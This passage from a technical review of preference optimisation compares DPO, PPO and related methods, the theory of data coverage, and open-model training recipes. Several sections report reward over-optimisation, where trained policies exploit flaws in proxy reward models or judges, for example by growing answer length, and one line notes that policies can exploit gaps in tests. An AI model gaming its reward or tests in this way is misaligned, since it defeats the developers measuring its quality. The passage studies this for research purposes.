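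The pattern partly held with real preferences. With Pythia 1.4B on AlpacaFarm, fresher samples raised the true reward, as scored by a separate "gold" reward model, both for REINFORCE and for a method that imitates the policy's samples in proportion to their exponentiated reward. The second result appears to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that order didn't matter for an imitation loss, but the kinds of stale data differ. In Tajwar and colleagues' experiments, stale responses came from earlier and usually worse policies, while a shuffled online run also contains responses from later and better ones. Imitating those better responses early in training could make up for the shuffled order.

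Taking several updates on the same samples did less harm than using stale samples. On Min Length, PPO learned about as well with eight updates per sample as with one, probably because its correction excludes responses that have become too off-policy. Imitating the best of several samples worked better with two updates per sample than with one, but got worse with many more.

Tajwar and colleagues explain the benefits of sampling and of the negative gradient as two forms of *mode-seeking*, a tendency to concentrate quickly on some of the good responses instead of raising all of them together. The RLHF objective is equivalent to minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which averages over the policy's own responses. Supervised learning on responses from the optimal policy minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, which averages over the target's responses. For a simple policy with a separate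 adjustable weight for each response, one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the log probability of $y$ by

$$\text{supervised:}\quad \eta\,\big(\pi^*(y) - \pi(y)\big) + c$$

$$\text{on-policy:}\quad \eta\,\pi(y)\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)} + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\right] + c'$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are the same for every response. Suppose the policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.20, 0.05 and 0.75, and the target is 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Leaving out the constants, the supervised step raises A's log probability by $0.25\eta$ and B's by $0.40\eta$. The on-policy step raises A's by $0.41\eta$ and B's by $0.17\eta$. A and B are equally good, but the on-policy step favours A, which the policy already writes more often. With enough steps both methods reach the target in this example, so the account concerns speed, which matters because real training stops long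 before convergence.

The argument is weaker for offline contrastive losses. Tajwar and colleagues prove that for any model there are preference pairs on which a negative gradient widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses at least as fast as imitation alone. The probability taken from a rejected response goes mainly to responses that are already likely, which aren't necessarily good. DPO lowered the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses when Pythia 1.4B was trained on AlpacaFarm. When the larger Mistral 7B was trained on UltraFeedback, DPO raised the probabilities of the chosen responses and lowered those of the rejected ones. Tajwar and colleagues think the UltraFeedback pairs were easier to separate because the two responses often came from models of different ability.

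If sampling and the negative gradient help in different ways, combining them should do better than either. Tajwar and colleagues tested this with on-policy DPO, using the reward model to label the samples. On Min Length and Skew Length, on-policy DPO learned faster and ended with better policies than offline DPO, PPO and imitation of the policy's own samples. On Mode Length, all the methods performed similarly. These results contrast with Xu and colleagues' programming tasks, where PPO had won easily, but Tajwar and colleagues caution that on-policy DPO will not always beat PPO.

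Tajwar and colleagues' conclusion depends on a condition that later work on coverage states formally. Sampling helps most when the best responses are rare under the reference policy, but then the reward model must score responses that the reference policy seldom produces. They therefore recommend preference data with broader coverage than the reference policy's own output. They did not vary the quality of the reward model, and their length rewards were unusually easy to learn.

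## Keeping the labeller accurate over many rounds (2024 to 2026)

Sampling new responses keeps a policy's training data up to date, but a fixed reward model must then score text that is less and less like its own training data. Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *D2PO* that most methods called online renew only the responses. The preference data these methods use usually come from the initial policy's outputs and then stay fixed.

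| Method | New responses | New judgements from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | no | no |
| PPO or online DPO with a fixed reward model | yes | no |
| Self-rewarding models and DICE | yes | no, although the labeller changes along with the policy |
| D2PO | yes | yes |

Online AI feedback is harder to place in the table. Singhal and colleagues treat its judge as a source of new preferences, which is right if the goal is to satisfy the judge. But if the judge stands in for people, it is a fixed labeller and can become less accurate over many rounds, like any other.

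### Renewing the preferences during training

D2PO stands for discriminator-guided DPO, and the discriminator is by default an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. The method uses a few expensive "gold" labels, from people or a trusted judge, to maintain a reward model that supplies many cheap "silver" ones:

1. Train the reward model on a small set of gold preferences, and give the policy some initial DPO training on the same set.
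2. Sample two responses to a prompt from the current policy, let the reward model choose between them, and update the policy with the DPO loss. Repeat many times.
3. At intervals, pick the recent pairs whose two scores are closest and have the gold source label them.
4. Update the reward model on the new gold labels, and the policy as well.
5. Return to step 2.

The reward model never trains on its own silver labels. Singhal and colleagues tested the method on four artificial tasks with exact rewards: using many different nouns, including as many of 30 common words as possible, writing text to which a larger language model assigns a higher probability than a smaller one does, and simplifying arithmetic expressions step by step. To compare the training methods, they began with a fixed set of 50,000 preferences per task.

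| Method | Unique Nouns | Word Collector | Contrastive Distillation | Math Expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 12 | 6.9 | 0.08 | −17.1 |
| PPO, fixed reward model | 24.9 | 6.7 | −0.20 | −13.2 |
| Online DPO, fixed reward model | 33.2 | 7.8 | 0.22 | −3.5 |

Training on fresh responses with the DPO loss worked best on every task, but on most tasks the reward model that labelled those responses agreed less with the true reward as the policy changed. At some points it was right only about half the time, no better than chance. Even training it on 50,000 preferences did not keep it accurate on the later responses.

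The main experiment gave every method the same number of gold labels, between 2,600 and 5,600 depending on the task. D2PO and a simpler baseline, which trained the policy only on gold pairs without a reward model, each used 1,600 labels at the start and the rest during training. Both did much better than the methods that used all their labels at the start. D2PO ended with a higher reward than the gold-only baseline on Word Collector and Contrastive Distillation and reached the maximum sooner on Unique Nouns, but it had no clear advantage in arithmetic. Collecting new preferences during training therefore helped more than adding the reward model, though the reward model increased the benefit of each new preference.

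Singhal and colleagues also varied the labeller. A separate DPO model, trained only on the gold labels and labelling with its implicit reward, did about as well as the Bradley-Terry reward model. When the policy itself was the labeller, training did not converge on Unique Nouns and arithmetic and did poorly on Word Collector, but it gave the best result on Contrastive Distillation. They suspect that training the policy on errors in the silver labels makes its later judgements less accurate. If so, using a separate labeller trained only on reliable labels matters more than whether its reward is explicit or implicit.

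The artificial tasks used small models, with 1.3 billion parameters for arithmetic and 125 million for the rest. For a realistic test, Singhal and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on UltraFeedback prompts with a budget of 500 new GPT-4 labels, which cost about $60 per run. D2PO again reached a higher reward than the alternatives, but results on AlpacaEval 2 showed no consistent pattern. The case for D2PO is therefore much stronger when the gold source defines the goal exactly than when it only approximates what users want.

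### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had measured what happens when a policy trains for too long against an imperfect labeller. A large "gold" reward model played the part of people and labelled the data for a smaller proxy. The policy then trained against the proxy while Gao and colleagues tracked the gold score. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve

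$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold score and the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. The gain is back to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$, which is $e$ times as far out, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. A better reward model moves the peak, but under this formula there always is one.

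Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three offline losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell, as it did for both online and offline training in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

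With a loose KL constraint, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The policy had not yet trained on any pair twice, so memorising repeated examples cannot explain the decline. Smaller models declined more, and the 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately. IPO, which has a fixed target margin, held up better than the other losses and showed little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the similarity to RLHF is the rise and fall in win rate rather than the exact curve.

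Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to poor coverage. Many policies fit the data equally well, including some that give high probability to responses nobody has judged, as in Xu, Fu and colleagues' three-response example. In a toy test with a single preference pair and a small recurrent network, all three losses moved probability to sequences outside the data.

The chosen responses also became less likely in these runs, which sounds like damage but need not be. If the reference policy learned from the chosen responses beforehand, their average log ratio is roughly

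$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\right] \approx -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

which has to fall as soon as the policy moves away from the reference. Win rates at first improved while this quantity fell, then declined as it fell further. The training statistics give little warning of the turn. For models of the same size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs predicted the win rate, so a developer needs some outside judgement to know when to stop.

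### Four rounds with a retrained reward model

Repeatedly retraining the reward model is the usual remedy for over-optimisation in RLHF. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether it solves the problem or only postpones it. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 AlpacaFarm instructions. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the pairs, and a 70-million-parameter proxy learned from the labels. A 410-million-parameter policy then trained against the proxy for 6,000 steps of PPO, with a KL penalty of only 0.0001, weak enough to leave it free to over-optimise.

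In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and it eventually became negative. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at the same KL divergence as long as each round's policy started from the supervised model. Training the reward model on the pooled labels from every round worked best, but pooling also gives it more data, so this result alone doesn't show that newer labels are better. In the runs that kept only the latest 1,000 instructions, the reward models had no more data than the first one. These runs also avoided the collapse, so up-to-date labels helped by themselves.

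Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from all rounds instead of pooling the data from those rounds. Averaging the models' scores or weights did no better than using the newest model alone. With proxy reward models of 160 million parameters, however, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one worked almost as well as pooling the data.

The choice of starting policy could undo the benefit of better labels. Policies that restarted from the supervised model every round were the most robust. Those that continued from the previous round's policy kept its mistakes. They over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Starting from a point between the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement, but the worst runs still did not recover. Xiong and colleagues had restarted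 iterative DPO from the initial model in each round. Wolf and colleagues' results support restarting when the labeller may be wrong, though they come from small models and PPO.

Most of the improvement from retraining came within three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. In every round, the proxy's scores diverged from the gold scores again once the policy had moved far enough from the data.

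Over-optimisation therefore occurs with or without a separate reward model. Offline DPO and PPO both fit a reward to a finite set of judgements, then push the policy towards responses that those judgements do not cover. The practical advantage of a separate labeller is that a developer can return the policy to its starting point and keep everything the labeller has learned. When the reward is stored in the policy's own weights, resetting the policy also discards the learned reward.

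### Length, tone and easy questions

Length is the best-documented shortcut. Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of DPO's implicit reward could be predicted from the number of tokens in a response. Length predicted more of the reward for weaker models and for models that a strong KL penalty kept near the reference policy. They suggest that a policy with little capacity to change first learns the simplest feature of the preferred answers, which in human preference data is often length.

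Correcting for length did not stop over-optimisation. In tests with the 2.8-billion-parameter model, a penalty on long responses raised the length-adjusted win rate, as judged by GPT-4. But the win rate still rose and then fell, and under a tight KL constraint the penalised model did worse than the ordinary one. The policy must have been exploiting other weaknesses in the implicit reward.

Such biases grow over repeated rounds because each round's policy supplies the next round's examples. The answers from Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding models more than doubled in length in two rounds. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a bias in tone. Meta's developers found overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" in the training data and used hand-written rules to reduce their share.

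"The Llama 3 Herd of Models" reports a problem with using a language model as a filter. When the Llama team kept only code examples that earlier versions of Llama 3 rated perfect for both correctness and style, benchmark scores fell, mainly because the filter had discarded the hard prompts. The team then revised answers to some of the hardest problems until they passed the filter. For general English data, a reward model and a prompted Llama 3 often gave conflicting scores, and keeping examples that either one rated highly recovered the most good data in an internal test. These filters selected examples for supervised fine-tuning, but a judge that favoured easy prompts in the same way would also distort the pairs for DPO.

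### What developers of released models did

In each of Llama 3's six rounds of fine-tuning, people supplied new preference labels by comparing responses from two different models to each prompt. Meta trained the reward model on all the preferences collected so far, but used only the latest batches for DPO. This agrees with the later experiments, which found that a reward model benefits from pooled data while a policy learns best from responses close to its own. The reward model selected answers for supervised fine-tuning, while people provided the labels for DPO. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review, notes that Meta also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better.

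Meta also found that training the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on its own code without outside correction did not help and could make it worse. The developers then ran the code, added tests, and asked the model to revise solutions that failed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. Running the code labelled each solution without relying on the model's opinion of its own work.

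For its open models Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the Allen Institute for AI instead collected responses from a varied pool of models and had a language model judge them, in the manner of UltraFeedback. After DPO, it used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the policy's answer against a known solution or a set of tests. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) adds that the 32-billion-parameter model needed no reward model at this stage, because its developers had switched from PPO to group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO compares each response's reward with the average for several responses to the same prompt, so it has no value function to initialise from a reward model.

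The developers of Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model described in *Olmo 3* (2025), dropped the judge too. For each of 200,000 prompts, they used an answer from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B as the chosen response and one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected response, without comparing the two. Neither answer came from the policy. Further supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's answers alone made the model worse, but training on the contrast between those answers and the weaker ones still helped.

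| Model | Who wrote the DPO pairs | What decided the preference | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | two different models per prompt | people | in each of six rounds |
| Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 | a varied pool of models | a language-model judge | for a single DPO stage |
| Olmo 3 Think | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | a fixed rule that the larger model wins | none |

Olmo 3 Think is strong evidence that DPO can be useful without fresh samples. The pairs may still have been fairly close to the policy's own outputs, because many of the reasoning examples in its supervised training came from QwQ-32B, another Qwen model. The developers also had to stop DPO early and tuned the size of the dataset, which fits the early decline that Rafailov and colleagues saw. The next table shows the 32-billion-parameter model's results at each training stage, including reinforcement learning after 750 and 2,300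 steps.

| Benchmark | Supervised | After DPO | After RL | After longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench, precise instructions | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2, chat, corrected for length | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO provided most of the gain in programming. It made the model slightly worse at following precise instructions, and all of the gain there came from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also improved the model more when it followed DPO than when it came directly after supervised fine-tuning.

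On chat, the longer run erased all of the improvement from DPO. A program could check mathematics, code and precise instructions, but a fixed Qwen3 32B judged the open-ended answers. Chat may have declined because the policy over-optimised against that judge, or because only about a fifth of the training prompts were general chat. The developers had removed the KL penalty and reported that this did not cause over-optimisation. That claim is more plausible for the checkable tasks, because a correct answer stays correct however much the policy changes, although a policy can sometimes exploit gaps in the tests.

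These recipes place DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as a way to use comparisons with less compute than the reinforcement learning stage needs. Lambert, who worked on both D2PO and Tülu 3, thinks DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons but remains popular because developers can quickly try out new data with it. He expects investment in reasoning models to bring reinforcement learning back for preferences as well. Closed developers seldom disclose who labelled their preference data or how often they renewed it, so the open recipes may not be typical of the strongest models.

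### Keeping a weak labeller accurate with written comments

Programs cannot check a short story or a research plan, and expert judgement is too expensive to collect for every sample. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested whether occasional written comments from an expert could keep a cheaper reward model accurate. They trained the policy with GRPO, so the work is relevant to maintaining a labeller but not to DPO's loss.

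In their first experiment, Qwen3-8B learned to write stories of about 1,000 words, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In their second, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan experiments for AI alignment research, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. A copy of each weaker model served as the proxy that scored its responses during training. Training directly on the expert's scores, with around 100,000 samples, raised those scores by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. Ye and Benton treated these gains as the most that training could achieve, and measured what share of them could be recovered by each method that used fewer expert scores.

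A short calculation explains how a proxy can become harmful without changing. If training raises or lowers each response's probability in proportion to its advantage under the proxy, $A_{\mathrm{pr}}$, then a small step of size $\eta$ changes the expected expert score by about

$$\Delta J_{\mathrm{exp}} \approx \eta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R_{\mathrm{exp}}(x,y)\,A_{\mathrm{pr}}(x,y)\big]$$

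Training on the proxy's scores helps while they are positively correlated with the expert's scores on the responses that the policy currently writes. Suppose the policy writes three stories equally often. The proxy scores them 2, 0 and −2, and the expert scores them 60, 80 and 40. Each story's advantage is its score minus the average score. The product of the proxy and expert advantages averages about +13, so training improves the expert score, mainly by making the worst story rarer. Once that story is gone and the other two are equally common, the proxy's advantages are +1 and −1 and the average product is −10. Further training then makes the policy worse, even though the proxy's scores for the two stories haven't changed.

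Ye and Benton tried two ways of correcting the proxy. In the first, they put the expert's guidance in the proxy's prompt, as a scoring rubric or worked examples. In the second, they fine-tuned the proxy on the expert's full written assessments, then every few hundred steps collected new assessments of the latest policy's responses and fine-tuned the proxy again. The table shows the results for stories.

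| What the proxy received | Expert samples | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's grading instructions only | only for checking progress | 8% |
| A rubric in the prompt, revised between rounds | about 3,000 in total | up to 35% |
| Fine-tuning on full assessments | 3,000, then 1,500 per update | about 80% |
| Fine-tuning on full assessments | 9,000, then 4,500 per update | about 80% |
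| Fine-tuning on full assessments | 20,000, then 10,000 per update | 100% |

Rubrics helped mostly in the first round, and later revisions added little. For research plans, rubrics recovered about 35% of the gain, no better than the 39% from the uncorrected proxy. Fine-tuning recovered the whole gain on research plans with 3,000 assessments at the start and 1,500 per update, about a tenth of what direct training needed.

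The comments mattered more than the scores. With as much data as the largest fine-tuning run, the policy still over-optimised against a proxy that learned only the expert's numerical scores, within 200 steps of every update. Each update restored the proxy's agreement with the expert, but the agreement soon disappeared as the policy changed. Ye and Benton still recovered about 80% when they used only the comments, with 3,000 samples at the start and 1,500 per update. Explanations of why a story fails apparently apply to more of the policy's later stories than scores do.

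Ye and Benton found that choosing which responses to show the expert made no difference, even when they picked the ones the proxy was least certain about. Singhal and colleagues had also found little difference between random pairs and the closest pairs in most of their tasks. In the experiments with rubrics and examples, most of the expert's effort went into checking for over-optimisation and choosing between candidate prompts. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and their expert was always a single language model. Human experts who disagree with one another would be harder for a proxy to learn from, so the savings in expert effort could be smaller with people.

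## Why fresh samples help, in theory (2024 to 2026)

The experiments leave open how large the advantage of fresh samples should be and when it should disappear. Several groups have tried to answer these questions with proofs. Most of the proofs rely on *coverage*, a measure from reinforcement-learning theory of how well the sampled responses represent those the best policy would give.

### The cost of a rare response

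If a policy $\mu$ supplies the responses and $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy, the simplest coverage coefficient is

$$C = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

The coefficient equals 1 when the two policies are identical and is large when $\mu$ rarely generates an output that $\pi^*$ generates often, so a high value means poor coverage.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses with rewards of 1 and 0.5, and the reference policy gives the better one only 1% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better response by $e^5$, or about 148. This raises its probability to 60%, which is 60 times its probability under the reference policy, so the coefficient is 60. Two samples from the reference policy include both responses only 2% of the time. In the other 98% of pairs, the same response appears twice, so the DPO loss is $\log 2$ whatever the policy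 does, and the label provides no training signal. When the sampling policy gives the better response 60% of the time, 48% of pairs include both responses, so the same number of labels yields about 24 times as many useful comparisons.

### Responses outside the data

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Importance of Online Data* that offline DPO needs broader coverage than RLHF does. DPO needs *global* coverage, which means that no policy may produce any response more than $C$ times as often as the reference policy does. Since a policy could always give the same response, the reference policy must give every possible response a probability of at least $1/C$. RLHF needs only *local* coverage, which applies the same limit just to policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

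Their counterexample for DPO has three responses, of which the reference policy generates only the first two. If training leaves the implicit rewards of both just 0.01 too low, then at $\beta = 0.1$ each has $e^{-0.1}$, or 90.5%, of its probability under the optimal policy. The missing 9.5% has to go to the third response, which makes the KL divergence infinite. With an error of 0.1, the third response would get 63%. Unlike the three-response example of Xu, Fu and colleagues, this one doesn't need a label that never varies, and DPO fails even though the implicit reward is almost exactly right on every response in the data.

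As in that earlier example, the infinity depends on the third response having a reference probability of exactly zero. If the probability is one in a million, a policy that gives the response 9.5% of the time assigns it an implicit reward of about 1.15. That reward may be badly wrong, but it adds almost nothing to the average error because the reference policy hardly ever generates the response. The response also adds only about 0.11 to the KL penalty. A realistic version of the failure is therefore an unwanted response that appears about one time in ten but has almost no effect on the training loss.

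RLHF avoids this if the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective does at least as well on it as the reference policy, which pays no KL penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\hat r] \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

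The policy cannot leave this region, so coverage outside it does not matter. For both methods, the shortfall from the optimum is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's responses. $C$ is the global coverage coefficient for DPO and the smaller, local one for RLHF.

The limit on the scores is essential. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same way if the reward model could give the third response an unlimited score. Developers routinely clip or normalise reward scores, but DPO's reward is a log ratio computed from the policy and has no natural limit. This difference is compatible with the equivalence that Swamy and colleagues proved in 2025, which assumes that both methods can express the same reward functions.

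The region can also be very large. With scores up to 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, it extends to a KL divergence of 20, so it includes a policy that always gives a response that has a probability of one in 485 million under the reference policy. The theorem shows a difference in principle, but it doesn't guarantee that RLHF's coverage is good for a real model.

### Fresh samples without labels

If DPO's weakness is that nothing limits the KL divergence outside the data, sampling can correct it without any labeller. Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) adds a KL penalty, estimated on the policy's own responses, to the ordinary offline loss:

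$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HyPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

At each update, HyPO computes the DPO loss on stored pairs, then samples responses from the current policy and compares their probabilities under the policy and the reference policy. The gradient of the penalty is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

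so a sampled response loses probability in proportion to how much likelier it has become. In the three-response example, the third response would soon appear among the samples with a very large log ratio, and the penalty would push it back down. DPO's own $\beta$ cannot do this, because it acts only on responses in the dataset.

Song and colleagues tested HyPO on summarizing Reddit posts with two Pythia models, averaging three runs for each and using GPT-4 as the judge. They also tested it on chat, training only the last four layers of Llama 3 8B and reporting length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

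| Task and model | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 1.4B: win rate | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Summaries, 1.4B: KL divergence | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Summaries, 2.8B: win rate | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| Summaries, 2.8B: KL divergence | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Chat, 8B: win rate (26.0% before training) | 28.4% | 30.7% |

Some of the benefit of sampling therefore needs no new reward labels. This is only part of the benefit, since HyPO's win rates on summaries were still below those published for PPO. Of RLHF's four components, HyPO restores sampling but not the reward network. Its KL term also adds a small policy gradient, with the log ratio as a penalty and no value function, so even this small change to DPO brings back part of the optimiser that DPO was meant to replace.

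Offline DPO often works even though no dataset can provide global coverage of every possible text. Song and colleagues explain this with a policy whose responses share features. In their example, the best response is missing from the data, but DPO can still make it more likely, and both the chosen and rejected responses less likely, because the comparisons show which features people prefer. Without shared features, DPO can promote a bad response instead. For a real network, the data may therefore only need to cover the relevant features.

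### How each round improves the sampler

Song and colleagues' coefficients describe a fixed reference policy. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, studied how coverage changes when the policy being trained supplies the next round's responses. They analysed policies of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\theta^\top\phi(x,y)\big)$$

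where $\phi(x,y)$ is a fixed list of $d$ features and $\theta$, which training adjusts, gives each a weight. These are called linear softmax policies. The optimal policy has weights $\theta^*$, at most a distance $R$ from the reference policy's weights of zero. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Coverage here depends on features: $C$ is large if the sampler's responses vary little in some direction in which the optimal policy's responses vary a lot. In the worst case it grows like $e^{2R}$.

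The algorithm is iterative DPO with a frozen reference policy, and it fits each new policy only to the latest batch of $n$ labelled pairs.

If $r_k$ is the distance from $\theta^*$ after $k$ rounds and $C(r_k)$ the worst coverage of any policy that close, the bound on the next round's error has the form

$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{c}{n}\,C(r_k)$$

with $c$ collecting the constants and logarithms. A smaller error means better coverage, which in turn leads to a smaller error. For a rough illustration, take $C(r) = e^{2r}$, $R = 3$ and $c/n = 0.0025$, and treat the bound as exact. The error falls from 3 to 1.0, then to 0.14, 0.057 and 0.053. Coverage is by then nearly perfect, and only the batch size limits further progress. Spending all four batches on samples from the reference policy would leave an error of 0.50.

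An offline method that samples from the reference policy needs at least about $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels in the worst case to reduce the error to $\varepsilon$, whatever loss it uses. On-policy DPO needs about $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ labels to overcome the same poor coverage. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these are $10{,}000C$ and $4.6C$ labels, ignoring constant factors.

These factors overstate the saving unless coverage is very poor. On-policy sampling needs the larger of $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ and $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples, where the second term is the usual number needed to estimate something precisely from noisy labels. With $R = 3$ and a $C$ of about 400, the second term is 90,000 and the offline requirement is about 4 million, so on-policy sampling needs about 45 times fewer samples. The number still grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, but coverage no longer multiplies that term.

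Labels matter most in the first round, when coverage is poor, and in the last, when the aim is precision. Kim and colleagues show that if $C(r)$ grows fast enough with $r$, the batches in between can shrink, and the total number of labels stays close to the number in the first and last batches combined.

### Learning from scores

The $1/\varepsilon^2$ comes from the labels. When the reward gap is 0.5, people pick the worse response 38% of the time, so it takes many comparisons to estimate the gap. A reward model gives its estimate of the gap at once. *Reward distillation* uses this by training the implicit reward difference to match the difference in scores:

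$$\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)} - \big[\tilde r(x,y_1) - \tilde r(x,y_2)\big]\right)^2$$

Kim and colleagues prove that with on-policy samples the error shrinks like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$, down to a floor set by the reward model's own error. They predicted that REBEL, an earlier method that used this loss with a moving reference policy, would eventually produce worse answers because the reward compounds. They propose either keeping the reference policy fixed or subtracting some of the reward that the policy has already learned, which they call calibration. A related method, preference distillation, trains on the win probability that the scores imply instead of a single winner.

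Llama 3 8B was trained on chat prompts with each method, using a fixed reward model. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 32.0%. Off-policy training lasted three epochs for the first two methods and five for REBEL.

| Method | Off-policy | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3% | 39.8% | 45.4% | |
| Preference distillation, fixed reference | 36.5% | 37.9% | 44.0% | |
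| REBEL | 33.9% | 40.8% | 43.8% | 42.9% |
| Reward distillation with calibration | | 39.0% | 42.7% | 44.1% |

Fresh samples helped all three methods that have an off-policy result for comparison. REBEL declined after its third round, as predicted, though by less than a point. DPO, which uses only which response won and not the scores, had the highest corrected win rate, so the predicted advantage of learning from scores did not appear.

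On Reddit summaries, on-policy DPO with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy improved over five rounds, while off-policy DPO levelled off early and then got worse. The on-policy run used new responses and labels each round, while the off-policy run reused the first round's pairs for five epochs. This result agrees with the theory but doesn't measure how many labels fresh sampling saves, because the on-policy run used five times as many labels.

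The theory also assumes that each round finds the exact minimum of its loss, so the order of the pairs makes no difference. It therefore cannot explain why Tang and colleagues' shuffled run performed worse than the online run with the same pairs. Fresh data may help in two separate ways, by making each label more informative and by suiting the small steps used in real training.

### When the better response never appears

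Even on-policy DPO needs a first batch of at least about $C$ pairs. If the best response is rare enough, the policy never starts to improve. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, using two responses whose rewards are again 1 and 0.5. The reference policy gives the better one with probability $e^{-1/(8\beta)}$.

Online DPO samples two responses, and both are almost certainly the same, worse response. The loss on an identical pair has no gradient, so the policy doesn't change and the same thing happens in the next round. With a probability of at least about 37%, this can continue for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, which is 6 rounds at $\beta = 0.05$ and 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. The policy learns nothing in those rounds, even though the labels are perfect and every sample is fresh. PPO would be stuck for the same reason.

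Xie and colleagues propose a remedy called XPO. In each round it samples one response from the current policy and another, $\tilde y$, from the reference policy, obtains a label, and minimises

$$\alpha\sum_{i}\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i) \;+\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)$$

over all the data so far. The first term rewards the policy for making the reference policy's typical responses less likely, and since probabilities sum to one, other responses must gain. If they turn out to be bad, the comparisons that they lose raise the DPO loss and outweigh the bonus. This applies an old principle, optimism in the face of uncertainty, which is to act as if untested options are as good as the evidence allows. In the proof's example, which lets the learner choose only between the reference policy and the optimal one, the DPO loss on identical pairs is the same for both. The bonus breaks the tie in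 favour of the optimal policy, and the better response appears in the next round.

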